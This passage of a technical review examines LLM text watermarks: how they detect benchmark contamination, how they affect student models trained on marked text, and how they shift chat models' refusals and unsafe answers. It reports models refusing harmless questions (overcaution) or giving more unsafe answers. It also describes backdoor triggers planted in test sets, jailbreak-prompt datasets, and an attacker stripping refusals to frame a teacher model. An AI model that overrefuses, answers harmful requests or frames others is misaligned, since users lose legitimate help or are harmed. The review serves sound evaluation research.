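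In a direct comparison with four copies of each question, the green-list test gave *p*-values of 0.61 and 0.13 on two benchmarks, while STAMP's were extremely small. Rastogi and colleagues used a weaker watermark (δ = 2) than the experiments in the table above (δ = 4), where each exposure had room for about two copies. Still, STAMP has an advantage in principle because it uses every sign of memorisation, not only a preference for green tokens.

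The method also worked on copyrighted prose. With about 100,000 tokens of conference abstracts in a training set of roughly 3 billion tokens, the *p*-value was about 3 × 10⁻¹². For 44 newsletter posts, it was 0.002.

STAMP requires the suspect model's token probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. In *Leave No TRACE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models using only their written answers. They rewrote datasets with SynthID-Text, trained three models on them, and asked the models the original questions. A separate model estimated the entropy of each token in the answers, and the test scored only the 40% of tokens with the highest entropy. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the *p*-values ranged from 0.05 to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷².

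*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) reports much weaker results for TRACE on short benchmark questions. TRACE gave a *p*-value below 0.05 in only 36 of 60 runs, compared with 10 for the green-list test on generated text and 58 for the paper's own method. About three of the 60 would fall below 0.05 by chance.

The watermark's secret key is a random set of 250 word pairs, drawn from words fairly common in the benchmark. GPT-5 edits the questions so that the two words of a pair appear together more often. The tester then prompts the suspect model to write 20,000 questions and measures how much more strongly each pair of words is associated in them than in the original benchmark. If the model never trained on the edited questions, this increase should pass a fixed threshold no more often for the secret pairs than for other pairs.

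If 5% of all candidate pairs pass the threshold, about 12 or 13 of the 250 secret pairs should pass by chance. If 25 do, the *p*-value is about 0.0009. Huang and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate cannot exceed the chosen level for any model whose text is independent of the key. The proof treats the suspect model's text as fixed and only the key as random, so it holds however the model works and even if its answers resemble one another. But the experiments covered only fine-tuning, and the rival methods had to use a weaker rewriting model than GPT-5.

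Tests on clean models with randomly drawn keys showed that STAMP can raise false alarms more often than its stated rate.

*DyePack* (2025) instead plants backdoors in the test set. These are triggers that a model learns to react to if it trains on the data. The method uses several triggers and randomness so that the tester can calculate the false-alarm rate exactly.

A simpler method is a canary string, a unique string of characters that the publisher puts in the benchmark's files. A tester later checks whether a model has memorized it. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that four widely used benchmarks, ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and MATH, have no canary. A canary is also lost when somebody copies the questions without it, but a watermark is copied with the questions because it is part of their wording.

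| Test | Prepared before release | Needed from the suspect | Control of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | nothing, but the tester needs similar unseen text | usually token probabilities | none unless the unseen text truly matches |
| Canary string | a random string | usually token probabilities | exact, if the tester ranks it among other random strings |
| Green-list rewriting | rewritten text and a key | top predictions | binomial calculation |
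| STAMP | one public and several private rewrites | token probabilities | *t*-test, with a real rate that can be higher |
| TRACE | rewritten text and a key | written answers | bell-curve calculation |
| Word pairs | edited text and a key | written answers | proved upper limit |
| *DyePack* | planted triggers | written answers | exact calculation |

Most existing benchmarks carry no watermark, so testers must use methods that need no preparation. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert ran 335 such evaluations in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) and got the right answer in 201. One method raised false alarms when the comparison text differed from the benchmark, and another was too weak for datasets as small as a benchmark.

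*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes an invalid comparison from too little evidence. A random key prevents an invalid comparison, but there may still be too little evidence to detect contamination, as the ARC-Challenge result shows. A negative result therefore never proves that a model is uncontaminated. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy of how tests leak, calls detection "a floor", meaning that there may be more contamination than a test detects.

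### Filtering a provider's own text

A provider can also use a watermark to keep its own models' output out of a new training corpus, a use that Sander and colleagues list in the TextSeal paper. Fernandez and colleagues mention an earlier example, a 2011 method that Google Translate presumably used to filter its own translations out of future training data.

The provider uses its own key to run the ordinary detector on each document. No student model is involved, so the mark is at full strength, and mistakes do less harm than in an accusation. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, a provider would discard a million out of a billion clean documents, or 0.1% of the corpus. If only one document in 10,000 came from its own model, it would still discard about ten clean documents for every marked one.

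Watermarks are easiest to detect in long, unedited passages. If half of all tokens would be green by chance, 65 green tokens out of 100 give a *p*-value of about 0.002. A 30-token comment with nearly the same share, 20 out of 30, gives a *p*-value of 0.05. If somebody edits the longer passage until 57 of its 100 tokens are green, its *p*-value rises to about 0.1.

Human writing around a marked passage hides it in the same way. A passage with 130 green tokens out of 200 has a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁵ alone. If it were part of an otherwise human-written document of 2,000 tokens, the *p*-value for the whole document would be about 0.09. TextSeal's detector searches for marked stretches within a document, and Sander and colleagues report that it still detected them with high confidence when the surrounding text made the document ten times longer. Such a search has to correct for the number of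 stretches it tests, or it will flag too many unmarked documents.

There seem to be no published trials of watermark filtering on a full training corpus, so estimates of its benefit rest on calculation. The filter can't detect text from other providers without their keys, or anything the provider's models wrote before it introduced the watermark. It will also miss much low-entropy text, such as code, and most text by student models that inherited the watermark, because their trace is usually too weak to detect in a single document.

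## How well students perform after training on watermarked text

To tell whether a watermark harmed a student, researchers need a control student trained on unmarked text from the same teacher. Comparing the student only with its own starting point isn't enough, because most students improve when they train on a stronger teacher's answers. Few studies include such a control, and those that do focused mainly on detecting or removing the watermark.

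### Mathematics

The TextSeal experiments provide the most direct comparison. Sander and colleagues tested their 3-billion-parameter students on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. Before training, the student solved 64.5% of them. The filter had left different amounts of training text for each watermark, so they repeated the experiment with equal numbers of solutions, and again with equal amounts of text.

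| Watermark on the training text | All usable solutions | 1,991 solutions each | Equal amounts of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 75.5% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| Gumbel-max | 78.8% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| TextSeal | 79.9% | 81.0% | 79.7% |
| SynthID-Text | 75.2% | 78.8% | 79.6% |

In the first column, TextSeal leads the control by 4.4 points, but a gap of that size is probably mostly luck. The control itself gained 3.3 points when the researchers removed about 400 of its 2,400 solutions, and less training data should not make a student better at mathematics.

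The size of the test explains much of it. For a student that solves about 77% of the problems, the standard error is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 1,319) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

and for the difference between two students it is about 1.6 points. Two equally able students would therefore differ by more than 3.2 points about once in 20 comparisons. The real figure may be a little lower, since all the students answered the same problems and probably failed many of the same hard ones.

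The formula doesn't account for the randomness of training. The Gumbel-max row gives some idea of how much variation this adds. Neither limit removed any Gumbel-max solutions, so those students should have been trained on the same text all three times, but their scores ranged from 77.7% to 78.8%.

Averaged over the three columns, students trained on watermarked text scored higher than the control by 2.9 points with TextSeal, 1.1 with Gumbel-max and 0.6 with SynthID-Text. These results show no sign of harm, but they aren't good evidence of a benefit.

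### Knowledge and code

In their 2024 experiment, Sander and colleagues varied the share of watermarked text in the training data and tested the 7-billion-parameter students on five benchmarks. Natural Questions and TriviaQA consist of factual questions, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. All scores are percentages.

| Share of training data watermarked | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU |
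|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.2 | 36.2 | 10.5 | 12.8 | 28.4 |
| 0% | 5.0 | 33.6 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 33.6 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 34.7 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 35.5 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 35.0 |
| 100% | 5.6 | 36.4 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 31.0 |

They conclude that watermarking has no significant effect on the students. The HumanEval score fell by nearly a quarter, from 12.8% to 9.8%, but that is a difference of only five problems out of 164.

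Variation between training runs is a likelier explanation than the watermark for the differences on MMLU and TriviaQA, though this is uncertain because only one student was trained at each share of marked text. On MMLU, the fully marked student scored 2.6 points below the control. The choice of questions can't explain that gap, because with about 14,000 questions the standard error of the difference is only about 0.6 points. But the student with half as much marked text scored 1.4 points above the control, when it should have lost something too if the watermark were the cause. On TriviaQA, which also has thousands of questions, the fully marked student scored 2.8 points above the control.

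Another reason to be careful with this table is that training on the teacher's text clearly raised only the MMLU score. The other four scores stayed within about three points of where they started. Those four benchmarks can show whether watermarked text damages what a student already knows, but they provide little evidence about whether a student learns less from it than from unmarked text.

### Reasoning, truthfulness and conversation

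Pan and colleagues trained an unmarked control to check whether their method of removing watermarks would damage a clean student. Its scores are also a useful baseline for their ordinary marked students. They tested the models on ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions) and MT-Bench (conversations that a language model grades out of ten).

For each model size, the table covers eight students trained on watermarked text. Five were trained on green-list text with different windows or hash functions, and three on SynthID-Text with different windows.

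| Student | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 billion parameters** | | | |
| Before training | 41.8% | 34.1% | 2.64 |
| Unmarked control | 44.5% | 42.5% | 3.99 |
| Marked, average | 45.2% | 42.8% | 4.06 |
| Marked, range | 43.6–47.8% | 38.8–48.4% | 3.75–4.24 |
| **1 billion parameters** | | | |
| Before training | 31.7% | 37.7% | 2.78 |
| Unmarked control | 35.2% | 40.5% | 3.15 |
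| Marked, average | 35.4% | 40.2% | 3.07 |
| Marked, range | 34.0–37.1% | 37.8–41.5% | 2.88–3.46 |

The averages are very close to the controls, even though the watermarks were strong. The green lists used δ = 3, and the version of SynthID-Text trades some text quality for a stronger signal.

Individual scores varied much more. Three of the green-list watermarks had the same window size (*k* = 2) and differed only in the hash function that turned the window into a green list. The larger students trained on them scored 44.6%, 45.6% and 48.4% on TruthfulQA. It's hard to see why the hash function should affect truthfulness, so differences of three or four points between single students probably mean little.

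At both sizes, the student whose teacher used a single fixed green list (*k* = 0) had the lowest TruthfulQA score. The larger student scored 38.8%, compared with 42.5% for the control. The smaller one scored 37.8%, almost no better than before training. The standard error of each difference is up to 2.4 points, and picking out the worst of eight students exaggerates the effect. Still, a fixed list is the watermark for which harm is most plausible, because it favours the same words everywhere. Repeating the experiment with several different lists would show whether this list was unusually harmful.

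Pan and colleagues also have some evidence for why the other marks do so little damage. For 1,000 passages ending in "the", they measured how training had changed the student's predictions for the next token. Training on unmarked text changed the predictions differently from passage to passage, but the extra change due to a watermark with *k* = 1 was much the same in every passage. This fits the idea that the student learns the watermark as a local pattern, while what it learns about a subject depends on the wider context.

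*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation in the student's weights. Moving the weights a short way along a "watermark direction" erased the trace, while the trace survived much larger moves along the direction of ordinary training. However, the watermark direction is defined as what remains after subtracting the ordinary-training part, so the two directions are perpendicular by construction. The result helps explain why the trace persists, but it isn't separate evidence that the student's skills are intact.

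### Losses before training starts

A watermark can also cost the developer something before the student sees any text. In the TextSeal experiments, this is the share of the teacher's 5,000 solutions that passed the quality filter:

| Watermark | Usable solutions |
|---|---|
| None | 48.0% |
| SynthID-Text | 48.2% |
| TextSeal | 47.0% |
| Gumbel-max | 39.8% |

The standard error of each difference is about one point, so the eight-point loss for Gumbel-max is real. A developer would need about 6,000 problems instead of 5,000 to get the same number of solutions. The solutions that remained were also shorter, averaging about 2,400 tokens compared with 3,300 to 3,500 for the others, so the Gumbel-max student had roughly 40% less text to learn from than the control.

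The filter rejected any solution that contained the same 100-character passage three times. The good GSM8K scores of the Gumbel-max students therefore apply to a developer who cleans the data. Without cleaning, a developer could end up with a student that repeats itself, as happened to Gu and colleagues. In their student's passages, 17% of the three-token sequences were repeats at *k* = 3 and 11% at *k* = 4, compared with 3% for the original model.

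The filter also removed wrong answers, so a watermark that made the teacher worse at mathematics would lower the share of usable solutions but might not affect the student's score. For TextSeal and SynthID-Text, that share stayed within about a percentage point of the control's.

Pan and colleagues noticed a similar drawback with the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues. The teacher followed instructions less well, so fewer of its question-and-answer pairs had the required format, and its answers were generally shorter. Pan and colleagues don't report how well students did after training on this data.

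Small faults in the teacher's text might get past a filter. In one test of a larger teacher, TextSeal lowered the HumanEval score from 97.0% to 93.3%, meaning six fewer programs passed. The programs that failed only with the watermark used type annotations without importing them, the kind of habit a student could copy. But when Sander and colleagues tried five keys, the watermarked teacher averaged 97.6%, compared with 97.1% for five unmarked runs. The scores varied more between keys (a standard deviation of 2.4 points) than between unmarked runs (0.9), though five runs are too few to measure this well. If a provider kept one key for a long time, every student would learn from text made with that key, whether it happened to raise or lower the teacher's scores.

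### Fluency

Students differ most clearly in how predictable their writing is. Gu and colleagues measured the perplexity of their students' text with a larger model, Llama 2 13B. Text from the original 7-billion-parameter model, which served as both teacher and student, had a perplexity of 11.8.

| Watermark | Teacher's text | Student's text |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 2, *k* = 0 to 2 | 16.5–17.5 | 19.2–20.3 |
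| Green list, δ = 1, *k* = 0 or 1 | 12.7–13.0 | 14.9–15.7 |
| Gumbel-max, *k* = 4 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, 256 starting points | 10.8 | 11.3 |

No student was trained on unwatermarked text. The closest substitute is the student in the last row, because its watermarking scheme leaves each response distributed almost as it would be without a watermark. That student's perplexity ended up near the original model's, so training on the teacher's text doesn't seem to raise perplexity much by itself. Training on text watermarked using a green list with δ = 2 raised perplexity by 63% to 72%.

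This penalty did not depend on how much of the watermark the student inherited. At *k* = 2, Gu and colleagues could hardly detect the green list in the student's text, but its perplexity was 19.8, about the same as at *k* = 0. This is probably because a green list flattens the teacher's probabilities in the same general way under every key. A student can learn to choose less likely words more often without learning which words the key puts on the green list. If a provider used a longer window to make its watermark harder to inherit, the student would therefore still lose fluency.

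The effect was larger in a smaller student, Pythia 1.4B. Its perplexity rose from 26.4 to between 56 and 59 after training on green-list text with δ = 2, but only to 27.6 after training on text from the 256-starting-point scheme.

Higher perplexity doesn't always mean worse writing, because repetition lowers perplexity. The Gumbel-max student at *k* = 2 had the lowest perplexity, 7.7, but about a third of its three-token sequences were repeats. Training on watermarked text seems to have little effect on benchmark scores. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that distilling a green-list watermark into Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity by about 0.9 to 1.9, while scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and MATH stayed within about two points of the original model's. The comparison doesn't include a model distilled without the watermark, so some of the difference could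 come from the extra training.

### How large a loss could go unnoticed

Adding two standard errors to the loss a study observed gives a rough upper limit on the harm. In the TextSeal experiments, the worst result for a student trained on watermarked text was 1.1 points below the control. With a standard error of 1.6 points, the true loss could be as large as 1.1 + 2 × 1.6 = 4.3 points, nearly a third of the about 14 points the control gained from training.

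The limits are less reassuring where students learned less from the teacher:

| Comparison | Control's gain from training | Largest loss not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 3 billion parameters, worst marked student | 14.3 points | 4.3 points |
| MMLU, 7 billion parameters, fully marked | 5.2 points | 3.7 points |
| ARC-Challenge, 7 billion parameters, average of eight | 2.7 points | 2.4 points |
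| HumanEval, 7 billion parameters, fully marked | none | 10 points |

On ARC-Challenge, a watermark could in principle cancel most of what the student learned without the loss showing up in the comparison. The HumanEval comparison can rule out almost no drop in score, because the control scored only 12.8%. Randomness in training would somewhat increase the largest loss that each comparison could miss.

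These studies rule out a collapse in student performance. For green lists, Gumbel-max, TextSeal and SynthID-Text, they would probably have detected a loss of much more than five points on school mathematics or multiple-choice questions in students of the sizes tested. None of the students had more than about 8 billion parameters, and the tests were mostly short questions in English, so there is little basis for extending the result to much larger students or to long tasks in which small errors can add up.

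A loss of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed, because the three control scores on GSM8K have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If that spread is typical, a researcher would need about 45 marked and 45 unmarked students to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss.

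## How watermarking changes a model's safety behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, answer harmless ones and avoid repeating falsehoods. This alignment training changes how likely the model is to choose each token, and a watermark then interferes with the choice at the last step. If a watermark made the teacher more willing to help with fraud, for example, a student trained on its answers could become more willing too.

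The main evidence that watermarking changes a model's safety behaviour comes from *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025; revised 2026).

### The experiments

Verma and colleagues ran four chat models with and without a watermark: Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used a green list with δ = 2 and γ = 0.25, and Gumbel-max. They tested three kinds of behaviour:

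- **Safety.** The models answered 3,819 harmful requests from five existing collections. A language model then judged each answer safe or unsafe, following instructions taken from Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content. A refusal counted as safe.
- **Overrefusal.** The models answered 680 harmless questions that look harmful on the surface, such as "How to kill a Python process". Here a refusal is a mistake.
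- **Truthfulness.** The models answered the questions in TruthfulQA, and GPT-4o-Mini scored each answer from 0 to 5.

Verma and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which gives a watermark more room to influence the text than the roughly 0.7 they consider typical for chatbots. In a separate test on Llama, they found an appreciable loss of answer quality only above 0.6, so the effects in a deployed chatbot may be smaller than those they report.

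### Results by model

Both watermarks lowered truthfulness in all four models, and the green list lowered it more. The effects on refusals and unsafe answers differed from model to model. The table shows each change relative to the same model without a watermark.

| Model | Watermark | Refusals of harmless questions | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Green list | +14.2% | fewer |
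| Phi-3-Mini | Gumbel-max | +43.5% | fewer |
| Qwen2-7B | Green list | −7.0% | +1.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | Gumbel-max | −9.1% | +3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Both | almost unchanged (0.4%) | more |

Verma and colleagues use the term guard amplification for a model becoming too cautious, as Phi-3-Mini did. It gave fewer unsafe answers, but only because it refused more questions of every kind, including harmless ones. In the opposite pattern, guard attenuation, a model becomes more willing to answer and less safe, as Qwen2-7B did. Llama and Mistral also gave more unsafe answers, but they had refused few harmless questions to begin with, so they had little room to become more helpful.

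The paper doesn't specify whether these percentages are percentage points or changes relative to the unmarked model. Phi-3-Mini's reported baseline is about 100 overrefusals, so a 14.2% relative increase would mean about 14 more, while an increase of 14.2 percentage points would mean about 97 more.

The published figures are almost certainly percentage points. Refusals come in whole numbers, and no baseline between 80 and 130 refusals can produce both 14.2% and 43.5%. As shares of the 680 questions, all five figures correspond to whole numbers of refusals (97, 296, 48, 62 and 3), provided that Verma and colleagues dropped the extra decimals instead of rounding. Gumbel-max therefore made Phi-3-Mini refuse nearly 300 more of the 680 harmless questions.

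Changes that large can't be due to random variation between answers. With 680 questions, the standard error of a difference is at most 2.7 points, so the drop in Qwen2-7B's refusals is also unlikely to be chance. For unsafe answers, the standard error is at most 1.1 points, so the 3.9-point rise under Gumbel-max is clear, but the 1.2-point rise under the green list could be chance.

The number of unsafe answers changed more for some types of harm than for others. In some models, the green list added as many as 200 unsafe answers about economic harm and 75 about malware.

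Watermarking also affected the larger models that Verma and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B. The green-list watermark made the Qwen model overcautious, while both watermarks made the other two less safe. Truthfulness fell substantially in the Mistral model but hardly at all in the Qwen and Gemma models.

Among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the green list damaged safety less in larger models, while Gumbel-max damaged it more. This is surprising because Gumbel-max, unlike the green list, is distortion-free.

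### Choosing among several answers

Verma and colleagues propose a remedy called Alignment Resampling. The watermarked model generates several answers to the same prompt, usually two or four. A reward model trained on people's preferences then scores each answer, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

A small number of answers can help a good deal. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the better of two random answers scores 0.56σ above the average, and the best of four scores about 1.03σ above it. Verma and colleagues use a more cautious lower bound:

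gain over the unmarked model ≥ σ√(ln *n*) / √(π ln 2) − ε

Here *n* is the number of answers and ε is the average reward lost to the watermark. The first term is 0.56σ for two answers and 0.80σ for four. Two answers are therefore enough to make up for this loss if ε is below 0.56σ.

With four answers, the watermarked models were about as truthful as the unmarked ones or more so, and gave fewer unsafe answers. The results were similar with a second reward model, except that Phi-3-Mini with a green list still refused slightly more harmless questions than it did without a watermark.

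When Verma and colleagues picked the most fluent answer, meaning the one with the lowest perplexity, the reward didn't improve for Llama with a green-list watermark and improved only slightly with Gumbel-max. This suggests that the watermark does more than make the writing less fluent.

Resampling makes up for the harm without removing its cause, however, and the comparison favours it by setting the best of several watermarked answers against a single unmarked one. An unmarked model would also improve with resampling. If scores vary equally with and without a watermark, as Verma and colleagues assume, both models would gain the same amount and the unmarked model would keep its lead of ε.

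It also needs more computation. Two answers take twice as much generation as one, and the reward model has to score both.

Another problem with Gumbel-max is that it produces the same answer every time under a fixed key. Verma and colleagues therefore changed the final step to convert the tokens' Gumbel scores into new probabilities and sample from them, instead of taking the highest-scoring token. This produces different answers, but the watermark is no longer distortion-free. A token with a probability of 90%, competing against one with 10%, now appears about 82% of the time on average.

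Resampling had little effect on detection. With two answers instead of one, the share of watermarked texts that the detector missed changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. But these tests used lenient thresholds that also flagged 4% to 10% of unmarked texts, so they don't show how well the remedy would work for a provider that needs very few false alarms.

### Why a distortion-free watermark could change refusals

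If a watermark leaves the probability of every possible response unchanged when averaged over keys, it must also leave the average refusal rate unchanged, because whether a response is a refusal depends only on its text. Plain Gumbel-max guarantees this only until a window repeats within the response, but most refusals begin in the first sentence, before a repeat is likely. A rise of 43.5 points therefore needs an explanation.

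Verma and colleagues offer two explanations for why watermarking changes a model's safety behaviour. The first is that Gumbel-max limits the randomness of sampling, which alters the course of an answer and so the model's behaviour. The second applies to green-list watermarking, where the hash assigns words to lists without regard to meaning. It may put words used in refusals, such as "dangerous", on the red list, and words used in harmful answers, such as "detonate", on the green list. They suggest that the direction of the shift depends on which list a model's safety-related words tend to fall on.

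Either explanation could plausibly account for a shift under a single key, but not for one that persisted across keys. The hash doesn't depend on the model's training, so over many keys the words of a refusal are green as often as any other words. If one key makes a particular answer more harmful, other keys must make it safer, or the watermark wouldn't be distortion-free.

The green list can cause a shift under any key, because it flattens the probabilities. Suppose a model opens its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 99% of the time and an offer of help 1% of the time, and one token determines which. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the chance of the harmful opening rises to about 2% on average over keys, even though the hash doesn't favour harmful words. The same effect would make a model that rarely refuses harmless questions refuse slightly more of them. But flattening can't explain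 the Gumbel-max results, which were larger.

An unlucky key is a more likely explanation for those cases. This is an inference from how the watermark works, and Verma and colleagues didn't test it. The same few formatting tokens come before every reply, so if the watermark window is short enough to contain only these tokens, the window for the first word is identical for every prompt. The fixed key then gives each possible first word the same pseudorandom number in every conversation, which Wu and colleagues would call a key collision.

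For example, suppose a reply that starts with "I" always continues as "I can't help with that", while one that starts with "Sure" answers the user. If the key assigns 0.9 to "I" and 0.5 to "Sure", the Gumbel-max rule makes the model start with "I" whenever that word has a probability above 13%. Across a set of borderline prompts where the probability of "I" is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, an unmarked model refuses half, but the watermarked model refuses 87%. A key with the two numbers swapped would make it refuse only 13%. The average over the two keys is still 50%, as the distortion-free guarantee requires, but a provider that uses only one of them gets a model that is either much too cautious or much too compliant.

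Several of the results fit this explanation:

- Gumbel-max shifted refusals more than the green list did in both Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2-7B, and it also creates stronger preferences under a fixed key.
- The direction differed between models. The hash works on token ID numbers, and different models give the same word different numbers, so one key can push two models in opposite directions.
- Overrefusal hardly changed in Llama and Mistral. They rarely refused harmless questions, so their first word was probably close to certain, and the key had little influence over it.

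The sample answers in the paper also show that the change can occur in the first few words. When Verma and colleagues asked for a tutorial on hacking a government database, the unmarked Llama model began with "I can't provide instructions", but with the green-list watermark it began with "This tutorial explores". These are selected examples, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

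Both watermarks made Phi-3-Mini refuse more and Qwen2-7B refuse less. If the direction of each change were random and independent, the two watermarks would match on both models only one time in four. The match is therefore some evidence against chance, but the watermarks may have used the same pseudorandom numbers, in which case their effects might not be independent.

Sander and colleagues also included MMLU in their five-key test of TextSeal, which used a different model. Accuracy varied more between keys (a standard deviation of 1.6 points) than between unmarked runs (0.5 points), so the choice of key seems to affect accuracy. But the variation between keys fell to 0.6 points when they switched the watermark off for windows that had already occurred in the same response. The first word of a response still carried the watermark, so most of the variation probably came from repeated windows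 later in the response. However, MMLU doesn't test refusals.

Verma and colleagues don't report comparing several keys. Testing one key on thousands of prompts can measure its effect precisely, but it can't show what another key would do. In their tests on Llama, strengthening the green list by increasing δ steadily lowered reward scores, but this could happen either because watermarks are harmful in general or because a stronger watermark amplifies the effect of one bad key.

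Repeating the refusal test with about 20 keys would distinguish between these possibilities. If the explanation is right, Gumbel-max should increase overrefusal under some keys and reduce it under others, with an average change close to zero. The green list should still show the small effect of flattening.

A provider could also avoid the problem by leaving the first few words of each reply unmarked. This would only slightly weaken detection in a long answer. SynthID-Text's list of used windows would also leave the first word unmarked, but only if the provider kept the list from one response to the next.

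### Tests that found no change

Three other sources report that watermarking left a model's answers as good as before, but none gives results for harmful requests.

In the largest test, run at Google, Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of live queries to a version of Gemini with the SynthID-Text watermark and an equal share to one without it, then analysed about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermark, but neither was statistically significant.

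This is good evidence that typical users didn't notice a decline in quality. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because few users ask borderline questions. Suppose 1% of prompts were borderline and the watermark made Gemini refuse 14 percentage points more of them, as the green list did with Phi-3-Mini. The overall refusal rate would rise by 0.14 points. Even if every extra refusal turned a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down, the change would be hard to detect. If users rated 1% of the responses, the standard error of the difference would be around 0.2 points.

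Ratings would be even less useful for detecting guard attenuation, because a user who asks for help with a scam and gets it has no reason to give a thumbs-down.

Dathathri and colleagues also asked people to compare the watermarked and unmarked answers that a smaller model, Gemma 7B, gave to 3,000 questions from a forum where people request simple explanations. The raters weren't asked to judge safety, and they had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

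Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. Anthropic's help page also says the watermark doesn't change meaning, quality or readability. The announcement gives no figures and doesn't mention refusals or harmful requests. "Content" might include them, but the announcement doesn't describe the tests, so outsiders can't tell how large a safety change the tests would have detected.

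Anthropic compares the watermark to a board game in which the players replace the die with the digits of pi, starting from a randomly chosen digit. The moves still look random to the players. The comparison works well for a single reply, but if many replies begin after the same formatting tokens and the key stays the same, it is like starting every game at the same digit, so the first roll is always the same. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how it treats the first words of a reply or how often it changes its key.

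Only the TextSeal experiment measured refusals directly. Sander and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answer 6,000 ordinary questions in five languages, with and without the watermark. It refused 0.7% with the watermark and 0.6% without. In 21 cases only the watermarked version refused, and in 15 only the unmarked one did. A McNemar test, which compares these two counts, gave a *p*-value of 0.41, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

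From the same counts, the watermark added 0.1 percentage points to the refusal rate, with a standard error of 0.1, so an increase of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely for questions like these. Whether the test could detect a change on borderline questions depends on how many it included. If they made up 1% of the set, or 60 questions, a shift as large as Phi-3-Mini's under Gumbel-max would have added about 26 refusals, which the test would almost certainly have detected. A shift as large as the one under the green list would have added about nine, which the test could easily have missed. The test included no harmful requests, so it couldn't detect an increase in harmful answers.

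The experiment used a single fixed key, and another result suggests that this key did change the model's behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the watermark covers the reasoning too. The reasoning averaged 240 tokens with the watermark and 207 without it. Watermarked reasoning was longer in all five languages, from 5% longer in Japanese to 28% longer in Arabic and Hindi.

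Sander and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling variance, but that is unlikely with 6,000 questions. They capped the reasoning at 2,000 tokens, so even with the widest possible spread in length, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 tokens if the two sets of answers varied independently. The observed difference is nearly three times as large. The key may have favoured openings that lead to longer reasoning, or the watermark may have caused more repetition.

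## Whether the safety changes pass to the student

No published experiment seems to have trained students on watermarked and unmarked answers from the same teacher, then compared how they handle harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and questions that test honesty. Pan and colleagues did part of this for honesty. On average, their students trained on watermarked text scored about the same on TruthfulQA as an unmarked control. For refusals, all the evidence is indirect.

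In the closest experiment, Gu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make a safe model look dangerous. Their teacher was Llama 2-Chat 7B with a green list (*k* = 1, δ = 2). They removed the refusals from its answers and trained Alpaca-7B, a much less cautious model, on the rest. They then asked the models toxic questions. GPT-4 judged none of the teacher's answers harmful, compared with 80% of Alpaca's before training and 71% afterwards. The student's harmful answers had a median *p*-value of 0.002 for the teacher's watermark, so someone who tested them could wrongly blame the teacher. A student can therefore inherit its teacher's watermark without its caution. But the experiment didn't include a student trained on unwatermarked answers, so it can't show whether the watermark affected the 71% rate.

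A change in the teacher's behaviour could reach a student in three ways. The student could copy unsafe answers or needless refusals from its training data. It could learn to favour the words that the watermark key makes more likely, and this could happen to affect whether it refuses. It could also pick up a trait of the teacher that a reader wouldn't notice in the training text.

### Copying unsafe answers and refusals

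Suppose that students imitate their teachers perfectly. A student trained on watermarked answers then refuses as often as the watermarked teacher, and a student trained on unmarked answers refuses as often as the unmarked teacher. If the watermark changes the teacher's rate of unsafe answers by *s*, and a share *m* of the training answers to such prompts is watermarked, then

difference between the students = *m* × *s*

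Given the shifts that Verma and colleagues measured under Gumbel-max, a copy of Qwen2-7B trained on fully watermarked data would give at most 3.9 more unsafe answers per 100 harmful requests. A copy of Phi-3-Mini trained the same way would refuse at most 43.5 more of every 100 harmless questions that look harmful. If only a tenth of the answers were watermarked, these limits would be 0.4 and 4.4.

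The student also needs examples of unsafe answers to copy. If 1,000 of a dataset's 100,000 conversations were harmful requests, a shift of 3.9 percentage points would add only 39 unsafe answers. A dataset of mathematics problems contains almost no harmful requests, so the watermark would add almost no unsafe answers.

Real students don't copy perfectly, and they can end up less safe than their teachers. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three students safer by training them on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. The prompts were about 28,000 jailbreaks, meaning requests designed to get past a model's safety training, in ten languages. On a separate set of jailbreaks, the teacher gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. The students did worse after training than before:

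| Student | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |
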